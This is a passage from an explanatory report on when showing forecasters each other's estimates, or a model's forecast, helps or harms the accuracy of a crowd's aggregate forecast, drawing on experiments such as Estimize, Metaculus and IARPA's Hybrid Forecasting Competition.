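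In the decentralised networks, individuals' errors also fell, by 23%, compared with 3% in the control groups. The spread shrank by nearly half, but the aggregate still improved. Becker suggests that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect such an improvement, and supports this with simulations based on the Zurich data.

The centralised networks produced the largest gains and the only losses. The distance between the hub's first estimate and the group's had a correlation of 0.92 with the change in the group's mean, so the group largely moved toward the hub. A hub could help even when it was less accurate than the group. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a hub who says 120 still pulls the mean in the right direction. An organiser can't tell which of the last two columns applies until the answer is known. Across all trials, centralised exposure had no reliable effect on the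 aggregate.

The mean improved in the decentralised networks because people with larger errors moved further. If everybody had moved the same share of the way towards the mean, it would not have changed. The size of a person's first error had a correlation of 0.41 with the size of their revision. Part of this is automatic, since people who are far from the truth also tend to be far from the estimates they are shown and so have further to move. But when Becker held that distance constant, a correlation of 0.25 remained. The groups in which this tendency was strongest improved the most.

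In the chats run by Gürçay and colleagues, the most accurate member of a group also changed their estimate less than the others did on 12 of the 16 questions. This evidence is weaker because they did not correct for distance. Both results suggest that people have some idea of how much they know, and that seeing others' estimates lets the less informed defer to the better informed.

### Other ways of showing estimates

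In *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups* (2017), Jayles, Kim and colleagues ran experiments in France and Japan in which people could revise their answers after seeing the average of some earlier participants' answers. Seeing the average improved the accuracy of both the individuals and the group. The researchers controlled the quality of the average by secretly adding virtual participants who always gave the correct answer. How much the group improved depended on the quality and quantity of the information.

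Jayles and colleagues report that, in their model, slightly wrong information could help a group more than correct information. The Zurich data suggest how this can happen. If people start too low and move only part of the way towards the figure they are shown, a figure that is somewhat too high brings them closer to the truth than the correct figure would.

A similar experiment with sweets in a jar, by Andrew King and colleagues, found that people overestimated when they saw the previous guess, a random guess or the mean. When the researchers instead showed the best guess so far, the crowd's median recovered to "a respectable 795", according to National Geographic's *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds*. One good estimate that everyone can see can therefore make a crowd more accurate. But an organiser collecting forecasts can't pick out the best guess, or add virtual participants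 who give the right answer, because both require already knowing the answer.

Simoiu and colleagues tested the effects of showing people others' answers on the widest range of questions, 1,000 across 50 subjects from flags to film ratings, with 1,707 participants. Depending on the condition, participants saw the crowd's answer so far, the three most recent answers, the three most confident answers or no answers. Showing the recent or confident answers made no significant difference to the crowd's rank among individuals, but showing the crowd's answer so far lowered it. On multiple-choice questions, the crowd beat 57% of individuals instead of 60%, and the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 72% to 67%.

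On numerical questions the crowd's rank also fell, from the 66th percentile to the 63rd, but its average relative error was slightly lower with the consensus shown (0.19) than without it (0.22). The researchers tested the ranks for significance but not these errors, so the difference in error may be due to chance. Still, the numerical results are less clearly bad than the headline finding suggests.

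A more important difference than this experiment's size is that, in the conditions with exposure, participants answered in turn and everyone after the first three saw earlier answers before giving any of their own. When the first three answers happened to be poor, the crowd that saw the running consensus never recovered, while the crowds that saw recent or confident answers did. The damage therefore came at least partly from the order of the answers, and it doesn't contradict Becker's finding about people who first commit to an estimate and then all revise together.

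In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), Joaquin Navajas and colleagues had people talk to each other instead of just reading each other's estimates. They asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, agreed on an answer in groups of five, and then answered alone again. The average of the groups' answers was substantially more accurate than the average of the first individual answers, and the average of as few as four group answers could be more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones.

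Each group could correct its members' obvious blunders, but mistakes that arose in one group's discussion did not spread to the others, so averaging across groups could still cancel them. A single discussion among all 5,180 people, or a single number shown to all of them, would not have kept the groups' errors separate.

Discussion in small groups carries its own risk of herding, in which people move towards the estimates they see and give up their own evidence. *Diversity of opinions promotes herding in uncertain crowds* describes an experiment in which groups of five discussed the prices of unfamiliar paintings and then revised their private estimates. People converged more when their opinions had differed more to begin with. Averaging blind estimates also helps most when people disagree widely, so an organiser should not assume that a diverse group will stay diverse once it starts talking.

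### The same exposure with two outcomes

Five people forecast how many applications a new grant programme will receive. Their blind forecasts are 40, 60, 80, 120 and 400, with a mean of 140 and a median of 80. Everyone then sees the mean and moves halfway towards it, a weight on advice of 0.5. The revised forecasts are 90, 100, 110, 130 and 270.

| | Blind | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast | 140 | 140 |
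| Median forecast | 80 | 110 |
| If 120 applications arrive: average individual error | 92 | 44 |
| If 120 applications arrive: error of the median | 40 | 10 |
| If 80 applications arrive: average individual error | 84 | 60 |
| If 80 applications arrive: error of the median | 0 | 30 |

Seeing other people's estimates makes the median more accurate if the answer is 120 and less accurate if it is 80. In both cases the forecasters are individually more accurate on average, so individual scores would improve even when the median got worse. The mean doesn't change, because every forecaster moves the same fraction of the way towards it.

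Mavrodiev and colleagues describe this mechanism in a computer model. It is a simulation and not a reanalysis of the Zurich data, though later discussions sometimes treat it as one. Each simulated person feels a pull of strength α towards the group's mean, m, and a pull of strength β towards his or her own first estimate, x. Apart from small random changes, the person settles at

(αm + βx)/(α + β),

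which is a weight on advice of α/(α + β). The ordinary mean stays put but the geometric mean rises, because a move of a given size is proportionally larger for someone who starts low. If the truth is far above the first geometric mean, exposure helps. If it is slightly above, a little exposure helps but strong exposure can carry the group past it. If it is below, any exposure harms. Mavrodiev and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether social influence is good or bad without knowing where the group starts.

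Their simulated people all respond to the group equally, however much they know, so the model leaves out what Becker found in real groups. Allowing for it changes the result. If person i has first estimate xᵢ and weight on advice wᵢ, then the change in the group's mean when everyone sees that mean is

new mean − old mean = −covariance(wᵢ, xᵢ).

The mean falls if people with high estimates move more than people with low ones, and rises in the opposite case. Suppose the person who forecast 400 applications is unsure and moves all the way to 140, while the others still move halfway. The mean drops from 140 to 114, which is closer to the truth whether the answer is 120 or 80. Seeing other people's estimates improves the mean when the people who pull it in the wrong direction move more than the others, and harms it when they move less.

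Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people, including those of Lorenz, Gürçay and Becker. For each question they measured whether the first estimates looked more like a bell curve or a distribution with a long upper tail, in which a few people guess far too high. The mean tended to be more accurate with social influence than without it when the first estimates had a long tail, and less accurate when they looked like a bell curve.

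To explain the pattern, they write the aggregate as

ω × (one person's estimate) + (1 − ω) × (the group's mean),

where ω, between 0 and 1, is the extra influence of that person. When a few absurd guesses dominate the mean, almost anyone chosen at random is closer to the truth, so leaning on one person usually helps.

But influence can help in most cases without reducing the average error. In the grant example, suppose the answer is 80 and ω is 0.5. The result is 90, 100, 110, 130 or 270, depending on who has the influence. Four of the five are closer to the truth than the old mean of 140, but the average error is still 60. More generally, if everyone is equally likely to be the influential person, the possible results average to the old mean, so their expected absolute or squared error cannot be lower than the old mean's. Almaatouq and colleagues calculate how often influence helps, and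 note that the conclusion may depend on this choice of measure.

In the real experiments, the size of the error also fell, which chance alone wouldn't explain. The influential people were probably not random, and those with absurd estimates probably moved towards other people's. The test also counts any group as more centralised after its members interact, even if everyone had equal connections. It is therefore more useful for deciding whether to show forecasters other people's estimates than for choosing a network.

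These findings apply most directly to quantities and dates, where one person can be wrong by a factor of ten. An organiser can reduce the effect of such errors without showing forecasters each other's estimates, by using the geometric mean. For the five blind forecasts it is 98, within 22 of the truth in both versions of the example. Some of the benefit attributed to social influence in these experiments may just come from correcting the ordinary mean, and a better average can do that without influencing the forecasters.

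Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so one extreme answer can't move their mean very far. They are more like the percentage questions that Becker used in seven of the 13 trials. The first estimates on those questions showed no consistent skew, so any gain had to come mainly from less accurate people moving toward other people's estimates rather than from correcting a long tail.

### Showing estimates in a forecasting exercise

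An organiser who wants people to see each other's forecasts should first collect and store a blind forecast from everyone. This preserves the blind forecasts even if people later revise them, and once the questions resolve, the organiser can compare the blind aggregate with the revised one.

Keeping both forecasts also shows who changed their estimate after seeing other people's. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using this information, because people who resist the crowd's influence may know more than those who follow it. Becker's results give this idea some support. But people can also resist because they are overconfident, and forecasters who learn that the organiser rewards resistance will have a reason to ignore other people's estimates.

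Seeing other people's estimates once may provide most of the benefit. In one task in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six estimated proportions, and the median individual error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exposure and only to 9.8 after the second. Participants saw only numbers, so results may differ in structured rounds where people exchange reasons.

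It also matters whether everyone sees the same thing. In Becker's decentralised networks people saw different averages, and in the Navajas experiment they heard different arguments, so no single error could reach everyone directly. Showing the whole group the same forecast removes this protection. If the organiser has only one participant's opinion to show, results from the centralised networks suggest that the group will follow it, whether it is right or wrong.

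A model forecast on everyone's screen resembles the hub of such a network but differs in three ways. Becker's hubs were ordinary participants whom the researchers chose at random and who had no special knowledge, whereas a model's forecast may draw on documents that no participant has seen, and so can bring the group evidence its members could not get from each other. The hubs also revised their estimates after seeing others, while a model forecast usually stays fixed. Finally, participants in the experiment did not know that a hub existed, but forecasters know when they are looking at a model's answer and can decide how far to trust it.

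The same arithmetic applies to both. If everyone moves the same share of the way towards a displayed number, and that number is closer to the truth than the group's blind mean, the revised mean is always more accurate than the blind one. If the number is further from the truth, the revised mean is less accurate when the number and the blind mean are on the same side of the truth, but may be more accurate when they are on opposite sides. An organiser deciding whether to display a model's forecast should therefore compare the model's record with that of the blind aggregate, not with those of individual forecasters.

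## Collecting forecasts all at once or in turn

In most of the experiments where seeing other people's estimates helped, everyone answered alone first. In many real exercises, people arrive on different days and answer in an open sequence, each seeing the earlier answers before giving their own. An organiser can avoid this by collecting all the answers before showing any of them, or by taking a blind forecast from each person, then showing them the others' forecasts and letting them revise.

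### How early answers can hide later evidence

Economists call the worst failure of an open sequence an information cascade. It starts when people find it sensible to follow the earlier answers regardless of their own evidence, so their answers add no new information. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch set out the theory in 1992, and Anderson and Holt studied cascades in the laboratory in 1997.

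Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and each forecaster gets one private clue that points the right way two times out of three. Each clue therefore doubles the odds in the direction it points. The event will happen, but the first two clues are misleading and the next four are correct. Everyone sees all the earlier answers and reasons perfectly, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own clue.

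| Forecaster | Private clue | If people answer yes or no: own probability | Answer | If people report probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 33% | no | 33% |
| 2 | no | 20% | no | 20% |
| 3 | yes | 33% | no | 33% |
| 4 | yes | 33% | no | 50% |
| 5 | yes | 33% | no | 67% |
| 6 | yes | 33% | no | 80% |

When people answer yes or no, the third forecaster knows of two clues against the event and has one for it. The odds of the event are 1 to 2, so the third forecaster answers no. They would have answered no with either clue, so the fourth forecaster learns nothing from their answer and is in the same position. The fourth and all later forecasters also answer no, although the six clues together support an 80% probability of the event.

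If each forecaster alone is right 67% of the time, the first two are both right in four cases out of nine, both wrong in one, and disagree in the other four. When they disagree, the process starts again with the next two, so a cascade eventually begins. One in five cascades is wrong, however many people take part. If 51 people answered independently, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But someone who joins late and follows the others is right 80% of the time, compared with 67% alone, so following is the best choice for each individual.

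Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch suggested that a group may do better if nobody sees any choices until a certain number of people have chosen.

### Why probabilities lose less

In the last column of the table, each forecaster reports a probability, and the next person can work out the clue behind it by seeing whether the probability went up or down. The sixth forecaster reaches 80%, the same answer as if all six had compared clues. But the organiser has to use that last forecast rather than the average of the six, which is only 47% because the misleading early clues count again in every later report.

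Real forecasters can't work out so exactly what each person in a sequence added. Someone who sees ten forecasts near 20% may treat them as ten separate pieces of evidence when nine of them mostly followed the first. In *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019), people answered in turn after seeing the answers of either about a quarter or about three quarters of their predecessors. Each misleading clue among the first fifth of the people lowered the accuracy of the last fifth by 2.5 percentage points more when people saw the larger share of answers. Groups that saw more answers also had more very good results and more very bad ones.

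Early errors persist even without a cascade if people give their own evidence too little weight. Suppose each person sees the average of the forecasts so far and moves towards it with a weight on advice of w. If the nth person's blind forecast would have been xₙ, their arrival changes the average by

(1 − w)(xₙ − old average)/n.

The first of fifty people determines 2% of the final average when w is 0, 16% when w is 0.5, and 49% when w is 0.8. If the blind forecasts have independent errors of equal size, the final average is about as accurate as the average of 23 blind forecasts when w is 0.5, and of only four when w is 0.8. The first person's influence fades slowly as more people join, and is still 31% with 500 people when w is 0.8.

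### Voting in turn

In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, Frey and van de Rijt (2020) ran eight laboratory sessions in which groups of about twelve people answered questions with two options, such as which of two shapes was larger. Some groups answered in turn and saw how many earlier participants had chosen each option, while others answered without this tally. The tally made individuals more accurate but majorities less accurate. On the 25 questions that most people got right alone, 179 of 200 majorities were correct without the tally, compared with 160 of 200 with it.

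In an online version with groups of 100, early mistakes on easy questions eventually disappeared, but on hard questions wrong majorities showed "no tendency to self-correct". One likely reason is that people trusted a large tally more than a small one. The same majority had about 1.6 times as much effect, in log-odds, on the second fifty people as on the first fifty. Trusting a larger tally more would be reasonable if the earlier answers were independent, but many of them were partly copied from others.

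The effect reversed on questions that most people got wrong alone. In the groups of 100, the majority was right on 30% of these questions with the tally and 9% without it. When a large crowd of independent voters leans the wrong way, its majority is almost certain to be wrong, so a few lucky early answers can only help. In the online groups of 15, the tally made no clear difference on these questions. Frey and van de Rijt sorted the questions by how the independent voters had done on them, which probably exaggerates both contrasts a little. An organiser can't sort questions this way before knowing the answers.

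### The Estimize experiments

The best evidence on forecasts of real events comes from Estimize, a website where anyone can forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) studied 2,516 of its users, a third of them financial professionals, and 2,147 earnings releases between 2012 and 2015. Users could open a page that showed everyone's individual forecasts and the current aggregate, which Estimize calls the consensus. The site logged who had opened the page before forecasting.

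Forecasts by people who had looked at others' forecasts were 0.73 cents per share closer to actual earnings. When Da and Huang allowed for differences between users, the gain shrank to 0.27 cents, so much of the first figure probably reflects who chose to look. But they estimate that the error of the aggregate forecast was 3.8 cents larger when everyone had looked than when nobody had, an increase bigger than the median error of 3 cents.

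This harm occurred even though looking at the page helped individual users on average. They had been giving their own evidence more weight than was best for their individual accuracy, and looking at the page brought them closer to the best weight. Their errors became smaller but more alike, and the increase in similarity outweighed the reduction in size. Users also relied more on the page when it included forecasts by the site's most influential members, whose influence was unrelated to their past accuracy.

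The average of the forecasts made without looking beat the average of the others on 59% of releases. This comparison is unfair to the others, because they made up only about 36% of the forecasts on a typical release, and averaging more forecasts tends to improve accuracy.

People who look at others' forecasts may also know less to begin with, so the researchers ran an experiment with Estimize in 2015. For randomly chosen stocks, the site hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen visitors until they submitted their own. These visitors could still see the average forecast of Wall Street analysts. The researchers paired each blind forecast with the nearest one in time from someone who could see everything, so that both aggregates had the same number of forecasts.

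The blind forecasts were individually about 0.2 cents less accurate, but their average was more accurate for 62 of the 103 releases. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001 for this result. An ordinary one-sided sign test on these counts gives about 0.02, so the evidence is real but much weaker than they report.

In the pilot round, which covered 13 of these releases, many people revised their forecasts as soon as the site revealed the others, moving about halfway to the aggregate. This let the researchers compare two forecasts from the same people. The blind aggregate was more accurate than the revised one for 10 stocks, less accurate for 2 and tied for 1. Most differences were tiny, with a median gain of a tenth of a cent. The two losses, mainly a large one on the drug company Gilead, cancelled out all ten gains, so the average error was the same.

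In November 2015 Estimize switched to asking everyone for a blind forecast first. Its aggregate beat the Wall Street average 56.7% of the time before the experiments and 64.1% of the time after the switch. For releases with more than 30 forecasts, the increase was smaller, from 62.4% to 66.7%, and could be due to chance. Other things may also have changed between the two periods, including the quality of Wall Street's forecasts. The evidence from Estimize consistently favours collecting blind forecasts first, but the gain is likely to be modest when there are already many forecasters.

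Wall Street analysts publish their forecasts in turn, and each can see the earlier ones. *Experts' earning forecasts* (2004) found that their errors on large American stocks were about ten times the spread between their forecasts, and attributed this to herding. Herding can't be the whole explanation, because news that no analyst could have known pushes all their forecasts off in the same direction even if nobody copies.

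### When seeing earlier answers helps

A forecast can't include facts that emerge after it is made. In the Estimize experiment, forecasts from the last three days before an announcement were about 0.65 cents more accurate than earlier ones, roughly three times the benefit of being able to see other users' forecasts. This is a reason to ask the same people again later. They can follow the news between rounds and still answer both times without seeing each other's forecasts.

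A better argument for an open sequence is that later forecasters can correct earlier ones. *Expertise determines frequency and accuracy of contributions in sequential collaboration* (Mayer, Broß and Heck, 2023) describes chains of four to six people. Each person sees only the latest answer, such as the position of Rome on a map, and either keeps it or changes it. In earlier studies by Mayer and Heck, the last answer in a chain was about as accurate as the average of the same number of independent answers. In the 2023 paper, people who knew more changed the answer more often and improved it by more, so the chain gave experts more influence without anyone identifying them. Such correction depends on people recognising a wrong answer, which is easier with a misplaced city than with a probability of 30%.

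In a prediction market, traders see the current price and buy or sell if they think it is wrong. Those who agree with the price can leave it alone, whereas a survey respondent who copies a visible average gives that average extra weight. A single trader with new evidence can move the price a long way and has a financial reason to try. The latest price already reflects earlier trades, so there is no need to average past prices.

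Earlier answers can also direct people's attention. *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems* (2016) reports that students who could see earlier votes picked out good explanations of course material more efficiently. Their votes also became concentrated on fewer explanations, and this herding seems to have helped. An organiser could use this by letting forecasters vote on each other's sources and arguments while hiding the probabilities.

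Open discussion need not cause herding if people have already formed a view. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020) varied which reviewer opened the discussion of a scientific paper and did not detect any pull towards that reviewer's opinion. Reviewers normally write their own reviews before the discussion, so the procedure is closer to collecting blind forecasts and then sharing them than to collecting forecasts openly in turn.

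### How Metaculus hides its forecast

Metaculus hides the community forecast from everyone when a question opens and reveals it later. Metaculus' *FAQ* says the forecast stays hidden "for a while", with no fixed length given, because the very first forecasts might otherwise bias later ones. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* adds that people could otherwise earn decent scores by copying the community forecast at all times.

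Metaculus (2022) examined the copying problem using its own tournaments. A bot that copied the visible median on every question would have won one tournament outright and taken about 15% of the prize money. Metaculus then considered a bot that answers 50% while the median is hidden and copies the median afterwards. In a preliminary analysis of two tournaments, hiding the median for the first 20 to 30% of each question's duration would have put this bot in the bottom half. This supports initially hiding the median as a way to reward skill, but Metaculus did not test whether doing so makes the community forecast more accurate.

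Metaculus writes that it could hide the median all the time if its only aim were to reward accuracy. But it also wants to give its partners and the public a forecast they can follow while the question is open.

The hidden period has two limitations for an organiser who wants independent information. First, it ends at the same time for everyone, so anyone who joins after the reveal can see the median before making a first forecast. Estimize's rule applies to each person separately, so it covers late arrivals too. Second, the blind forecasts gradually drop out of the published figure, which favours recent forecasts and uses only each person's latest one. By default, a forecast also lapses after 10% of the question's lifetime unless its author renews it. Anyone who wants the blind aggregate has to save it at the reveal, which is also when Metaculus normally calculates its "spot" scores from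 the forecasts standing at that moment.

### When to take the first and last forecasts

An organiser who plans to average people's answers should collect blind forecasts first. An open sequence makes more sense when the latest answer counts as the result, as in a market or a chain.

People should make their first forecast after reading the question, the resolution rules and any background material, but before seeing anyone else's estimate, including a market price. (The next section discusses whether they should also do so before seeing a model's forecast.) People who join late should do the same. An organiser who plans to combine these blind forecasts should collect them within a few days of each other. Otherwise, some differences between the forecasts will only reflect how much news each person had seen.

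The last forecast should come as late as possible while still leaving time to inform the decision. Everyone should either change their number or confirm it, because otherwise it's unclear whether someone who left a forecast unchanged still believes it or has forgotten about it.

The organiser should store both forecasts, along with the time of each and the estimates on the screen when it was made. In the second round of the Estimize experiment, people revised their blind forecasts two days later on average. News could have arrived in between, so Da and Huang compared blind and revised forecasts using only the pilot.

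Hiding others' forecasts from a randomly chosen group until the end makes it possible to estimate how much seeing those forecasts changes people's answers. Suppose this group's average rises from 30% to 42% over a month, while the average of those who see each other's forecasts rises from 30% to 50%. News and further thought then account for about 12 points of the second group's rise, and seeing other people's forecasts for about 8.

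## Showing forecasters a model's forecast

In 2019 more than a thousand people took part in a randomised test of whether seeing a model's forecast makes forecasters more accurate. The models extrapolated from historical data and had little in common with today's chatbots. Experiments with language models are closer to what forecasters now do, but they cover far fewer questions and provide little evidence about the aggregate forecast.

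### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition over several years. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which reuses its data, describes the competition's aims as comparing people with statistical models and finding out whether people forecast better when they can see the models' predictions.

In the main trial, from April to November 2019, 1,085 people answered 398 questions on subjects such as elections, exchange rates, disease and armed conflict. Of the participants, 547 used SAGE, a platform that combined human and model forecasts. The other 538, the control group, used a separate platform without historical charts or model forecasts.

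The best official aggregate from SAGE, the hybrid system, had a Brier score of 0.307, about 10% better than the human-only control group's 0.340. (The competition added up the squared errors over all possible answers, so its scores run from 0 to 2.) Showing people the models' forecasts explains only part of this gain, which also reflects a better formula for combining forecasts and a larger crowd. Applying the SAGE team's formula to the control group's forecasts produced 31% of the improvement by itself. Adding the forecasts of SAGE's users raised this to 97%, and adding the models' forecasts to the aggregate supplied the rest. SAGE's best aggregate drew on both groups, so it had about twice as many forecasters as the control aggregate.

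A comparison within SAGE is cleaner. The team randomly assigned 190 people to see charts of historical data and 158 to see the same charts with a forecast from ARIMA, a standard method of extrapolating from a series' past values. Another 199 could also change the model's settings. Charts and model forecasts were available for 177 of the 398 questions.

Seeing the model's forecast hardly changed the average individual's accuracy. People who saw the ARIMA forecast did 0.01 standard deviations better than those who saw only charts, using the standard deviation of scores on a question. The gain was larger among the more accurate forecasters, at 0.065 for the 25th percentile. People who could adjust the model did 0.05 better than the charts-only group on average, but they rarely used the extra tools and did not do well on the questions that had charts.

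On questions for which SAGE's strongest model was available, the aggregate of people who could see model forecasts scored 6% better than the aggregate of people who could not. Adding model forecasts to the aggregate afterwards improved it by another 2 to 3%. Neither improvement was statistically significant on its own, so even an eight-month competition did not establish that showing people model forecasts helps the aggregate, though there was no sign of harm either.

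The models probably helped because they failed on different questions from the crowd. Across questions, the scores of the best model and the best human-only aggregate had a correlation of only 0.3. The model also helped most when there were few forecasters. When the team removed forecasters at random to imitate a platform with too many questions, adding the model forecasts prevented much of the loss in the aggregate's accuracy. An organiser with five forecasters per question therefore has more to gain from a model than one with fifty.

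### How far people move towards a model

*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) studied an earlier season of the competition, held in 2018 with unpaid volunteers. All the forecasters saw historical charts, and a randomly chosen group also saw an ARIMA forecast with its range of uncertainty. The researchers had no blind forecasts from that group, so they used the control group's forecasts to estimate what its members would have thought without the model. If people's weight on advice is w, the variance of their forecasts should shrink to (1 − w)² times its original size, and their average should move towards the model's forecast.

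They estimated that people gave an average weight of 0.86 to their own view and 0.14 to the model's forecast. The variance of the forecasts was 0.073 in the control group and 0.052 in the group that saw the model's forecast. (One sentence of the paper swaps the two groups, but under its equations only the group that saw the model's forecast can have the smaller variance.) The weights and variances are consistent, since 0.86² × 0.073 is 0.054, close to the observed 0.052.

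Better forecasters gave the model more weight, about 0.15 compared with 0.07 among the less skilled, and used it more selectively. Abeliuk and colleagues measured how helpful the model was on each question by the share of the control group that it outperformed. When this share rose by one standard deviation, skilled forecasters increased their weight on the model by 0.046. Less skilled forecasters increased theirs by 0.015, which could be chance. The forecasters could not see this measure, so the skilled ones must have judged from the question and the charts when the model was likely to do well. Or people may forecast well because they can tell when to trust a model, and we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

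People also changed their forecasts more when the model's forecast supported what they already believed, and this tendency was nearly twice as strong among less skilled forecasters. Such agreement makes people more confident but may not give them any new information.

A weight of 0.14 is too small to harm a crowd's forecast much. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found much larger weights. In each of 32 rounds, 69 people made a forecast, saw advice and then made a final forecast. In rounds with a single adviser, the estimated weight was 0.65 for an "enterprise" AI and 0.55 for both a "personal" AI and a human expert. Averaging over participants instead gives lower weights of 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert.

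The tasks, participants and methods all differed from those of 2018, so better models may not be the reason for the increase. The following table shows how much the size of the weight matters by applying these weights to the invented crowd from the first section, in which each of the fifty people has an error variance of 1 and the model has an error variance of 0.25.

| Weight on the model | One forecaster | Average of fifty, human errors independent | Average of fifty, human errors correlated at 0.3 |
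|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (blind) | 1 | 0.020 | 0.314 |
| 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.020 | 0.237 |
| 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.080 | 0.139 |
| 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.108 | 0.144 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.161 | 0.173 |

At the weight estimated for 2018, the model leaves the independent crowd's aggregate unchanged and improves the correlated crowd's. At a weight of 0.65, it makes the independent crowd's error variance about five times as large and cuts the correlated crowd's by more than half. The lack of visible harm in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition is therefore weak evidence about forecasters who rely heavily on a model. Forecasters now have good reason to rely heavily on one, since the Forecasting Research Institute finds the best systems about as accurate as superforecasters.

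An organiser can't safely rely on earlier studies to predict how much weight forecasters will give a model's forecast, because even the effect of calling advice "AI" is uncertain. Abeliuk and colleagues cite research in which people moved less towards advice labelled as statistical. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) cites an experiment by Logg in which people who knew nothing about the quality of the predictions followed them more when they seemed to come from an algorithm.

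### Language models as assistants

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested how accurately people forecast, individually and in aggregate, with help from a language model. In November 2023 they asked 991 people to forecast six quantities, including the Dow Jones Transportation Average and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December. Each person could chat with an AI assistant while forecasting. One group had GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster, and another had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker chatbot that would not make forecasts, so the experiment cannot show how people would have done without any AI help.

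| Average error (control group's standard deviation = 1) | Weak chatbot | Good assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Group median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Individuals, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group median, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Over all six questions, the assistants reduced individual error by 24 to 28%, and neither made the group's median worse. The biased assistant helped as much as the good one, largely because of a question about Bitcoin's "hash rate", a measure of the network's computing power. Many people seem to have confused it with Bitcoin's price and given answers that were far too low. The median answer was 100,000 times higher in the group with the biased assistant, which happened to bring it closer to the truth.

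Without that question, the biased assistant still made individuals 29% more accurate, but it nearly doubled the error of their median. When the researchers asked the biased assistant for its own forecasts, they were too high on all six questions, by 471% for migrant arrivals and 322% for the number of AI papers. A median can't remove a shared error like this, but people who would otherwise have guessed wildly could still do better by listening to the assistant. The good assistant improved both individual accuracy and the median on the same five questions, so consulting a model need not harm the aggregate if the model is good enough.

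The researchers dropped the Bitcoin question after seeing the results, so the reversal is only suggestive. They reasonably conclude that their data show no consistent damage to the wisdom of the crowd, but they also describe the result as evidence against the worry that AI makes forecasts more alike. They tested this only through the error of the median, which can stay the same while the forecasts become much more similar. They also had no blind forecasts, so they could not tell how far anyone had moved.

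Six questions are too few to settle the matter. A sign test, which counts only which group did better on each question, would need all six differences to point the same way to reach the usual 5% level. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the good assistant's median error is 0.51 to 0.53, yet removing one question changes the estimate to 0.11. The interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of participants, but not from the choice of questions.

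A more recent pilot, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), used live questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Ming put 78 people in teams of three, and 14 of the 26 teams could talk freely to one of four language models. Each person submitted their own forecast. Ming then sorted the people with AI access by how they had used it.

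| Forecasters | Number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the model to check a guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket | – | 0.035 |

The average score of all 42 people with AI access was about 0.136, barely better than the 0.147 of those without it and far worse than that of the models alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly notes that studies typically fail to find that people and AI complement each other.

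The nine people who reasoned with the model did very well. Ming writes that they matched or beat the market, though their average was slightly worse than the market's. They also scored higher than other AI users on curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to take another person's perspective. But nobody assigned them to work this way, and forecasters who would have done well anyway may have talked to the model differently. Teammates also influenced each other, so the nine results provide less evidence than nine independent ones would.

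The second row is also puzzling. Even the weakest of the four models scored 0.071 alone, so people who simply submitted the models' baseline forecasts should have done better than 0.104. They may have received different answers in conversation, or changed them for the worse. To find out which happened, an organiser needs to save the conversations along with the forecasts. Ming did not report the accuracy of any aggregate, so we can't tell from the pilot whether the successful users would have improved a crowd's forecast.

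### When models see the human forecast

Researchers have also done the reverse and shown human forecasts to models. In the second study of *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament held in late 2023 and early 2024. The researchers then showed the models the median human forecast and let them revise their own. The prompt included a warning against giving the crowd too little or too much weight.

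Both models improved after seeing the crowd's median forecast, but averaging their first forecasts with the median would have improved them more. GPT-4's Brier score went from 0.17 to 0.14, and averaging would have scored 0.13. For Claude 2, the three scores were 0.22, 0.15 and 0.14. Both models changed their forecasts more when the crowd disagreed with them more. The paper finds the advantage of averaging significant for each model, but its test counts 93 forecasts per model when there were only 31 outcomes, so the advantage is less certain than it looks. The models are also long out of date, and newer ones may be better at using a crowd's forecast.

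### Mistakes in combining the two forecasts

People often give a model the same weight whether or not they have information it lacks. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, reports an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. For some predictions, participants had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They still gave the algorithm nearly constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61%.

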